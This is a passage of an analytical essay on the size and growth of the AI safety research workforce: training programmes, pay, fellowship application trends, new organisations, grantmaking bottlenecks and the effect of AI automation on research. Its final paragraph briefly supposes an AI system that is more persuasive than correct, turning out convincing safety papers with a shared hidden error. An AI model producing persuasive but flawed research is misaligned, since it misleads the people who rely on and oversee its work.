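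Some newer programmes target people the usual route misses. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, a fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. These programmes add training places for groups in which qualified people may already be waiting.

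### Pay and offers from AI companies

An AI safety position doesn't help the field if the person it was meant for turns it down. Fellowships and non-profits recruit people who understand machine learning, and AI companies want the same people to build their products. A warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful may even make the companies' offers more attractive.

Some training pays well. Anthropic offers its fellows $3,850 a week (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*), which would come to about $200,000 over a full year, but the fellowship lasts four months and very few people get in. Other entry routes pay little or nothing. People who recruit and train researchers earn less than technical staff, and *Building the field of AI safety* warns that their experience is worth relatively little outside AI safety.

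At least three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three said they could afford the change but knew others who couldn't. Unpaid preparation therefore favours people with savings or a working partner, no matter how many others share their concern.

Low pay does the most damage where applicants are already scarce. If a third of the people offered 300 junior posts go to AI companies instead, employers can fill the posts from a long reserve list, but they have no such list if a third of 20 suitable senior candidates do the same. Raising senior salaries could then add more researchers than publicity would, although AI companies can usually afford to raise theirs further.

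AI companies also employ safety researchers, so joining one doesn't necessarily mean leaving the field. One case study in the March 2026 post is about a former director of Harvard's student AI safety group who eventually joined OpenAI. A count of safety researchers should include him only if he works on safety there, which may not be clear from his job title.

### Whether attention brought more applicants

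Applications to fellowships rose after the publicity of 2023, but nobody has shown how much of the rise the publicity caused. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so the number of applicants per place rose from about three to about 23. In those three years, ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of researchers signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, jobs in AI became much more desirable, and MATS became well known. MATS's published counts of completed applications begin in 2024, too late to show whether applications jumped in the months after the statement.

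The largest recent increase in applications came before the publicity of September 2026. MATS received 1,454 completed applications in summer 2025 and 2,210 a year later, a rise of 52%. In the 2026 round, applicants chose their mentors only after passing two earlier stages, which was a new procedure. This probably made the first form easier to complete, which could account for part of the increase.

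AI tools have made the number of applications a worse measure of interest. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, recruiters describe candidates whose CVs matched the job description suspiciously well but who could not talk about the listed experience on a call. A candidate who needed a weekend for one application in 2022 may now send ten in an evening. The number of people who pass a supervised test would be a better measure.

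The interviews provide some evidence that publicity reaches new people. Five interviewees said growing public discussion of AI risk was drawing in professionals from well outside the existing community. They also mentioned cuts in government, charities and large technology companies, which had left experienced people looking for meaningful work. The article doesn't separate the two causes, and someone who lost a government job might not have turned to AI safety without both.

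It is too early to tell whether the surge of public attention in September 2026 led more people to become researchers. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge, which followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but gives no figures for applications, and no fellowship appears to have published any since. Many winter programmes had already closed by October, as cleverhack notes, and the deadline for MATS's autumn round was 7 June. Someone who decided in September to change career may have had to wait for the next round to apply.

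Even a large increase in MATS's summer applications in 2027 might not be due to the September news, since another 50% growth would bring them to about 3,300 without it. Fellowships could learn more by asking every applicant when and from whom they first heard of the problem, and then checking whether those who named the September news were as likely as the rest to receive an offer.

### From public concern to paid posts

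Publicity can also increase the number of jobs, by persuading governments and donors to pay for them. The founding dates of the organisations in the 2025 headcount suggest that this may have happened after 2023:

| Year founded | Technical organisations | Policy, governance and advocacy organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

About as many technical organisations were founded in the year before the publicity as in the years after it, while organisations for policy, governance and advocacy became much more common. The lists are incomplete, and one of the 11 policy entries for 2024 is the new advocacy work of the much older Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the pattern makes sense if public attention leads to new research groups more slowly than it creates demand for people who can write rules and explain the problem.

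Government institutes are the clearest case of interest turning into researchers, since all three in the headcount date from 2023 or later. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after the open letter calling for a pause, and turned it into a permanent institute that November. Officials were also reacting to ChatGPT and to private advice from people in the field, so public concern was only part of the reason.

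Such an institute can support researchers it doesn't employ. In July 2025 Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research. If, for illustration, one researcher cost £150,000 a year including equipment and administration, the fund would support 100 researchers for a year. It could also reach established scientists who would never apply for a fellowship, because they could study alignment without leaving their universities.

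Somebody has to decide who gets the money before it can create jobs. The Coefficient Giving team that funds training and recruitment gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and now has 11 staff, or nearly $14 million per person. Only an estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and some say they leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them. If a burst of public concern brought in new donors, a shortage of people to evaluate proposals could delay their grants.

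Some rejected applicants create jobs themselves. Five of the professionals in the 2026 interviews had begun building their own projects after months of applications. In this way, publicity could eventually help even a field with few posts, though new organisations also need funding, and several small ones may duplicate each other's work.

### What a headcount measures when AI does research

All these numbers rest on the assumption that people do the research. As AI systems take over more of it, a field could produce far more research without hiring anyone, and it may need different kinds of people.

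Suppose running experiments and writing code take 60% of a project's time, and choosing the question and checking the results take 40%. If AI systems make the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 0.40 + 0.60/10 = 0.46 of its former time, so the same team can finish about 2.2 times as many projects. Even if the first part took no time, the team could finish only 2.5 times as many, because people would still have to do the rest. The percentages are invented, but any work that people can't hand over to AI will set a similar limit.

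In that situation, people who can choose good questions and spot false results become more valuable, and people who mainly run experiments become less valuable. According to the April 2026 analysis, employers' needs are already shifting towards senior people. This shift makes the shortage of mentors more serious and weakens the case for publicity that attracts mostly students.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expected AI systems to surpass the best human experts in about 2028, and so would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. A student who first hears of the problem in 2026 and takes as long as Hobbhahn did to start research might be too late to do any. Another commenter replied that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes through their own research, and that newcomers no longer need five years' experience because AI models can fill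 the gaps in their knowledge. Both could be right about different people, since an automated researcher is less likely to replace a future government adviser than a future programmer.

Computing power becomes a limit on safety research, along with the number of researchers. If Anthropic doubled the share of its research computing that goes to safety, which was 6% in July, and used the extra capacity for AI systems running safety experiments, it might do much more safety research with the same number of people. The ratio of safety researchers to people building AI would not reflect this change, or a much larger shift of automated research towards making AI more capable.

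More research is useful only if it is correct. An AI system that has become better at convincing people than at being right could produce a thousand persuasive safety papers containing the same hidden mistake. The field's capacity would then depend on how many people could find the mistake and how much time they had to look, so its total headcount would be a poor measure of that capacity.
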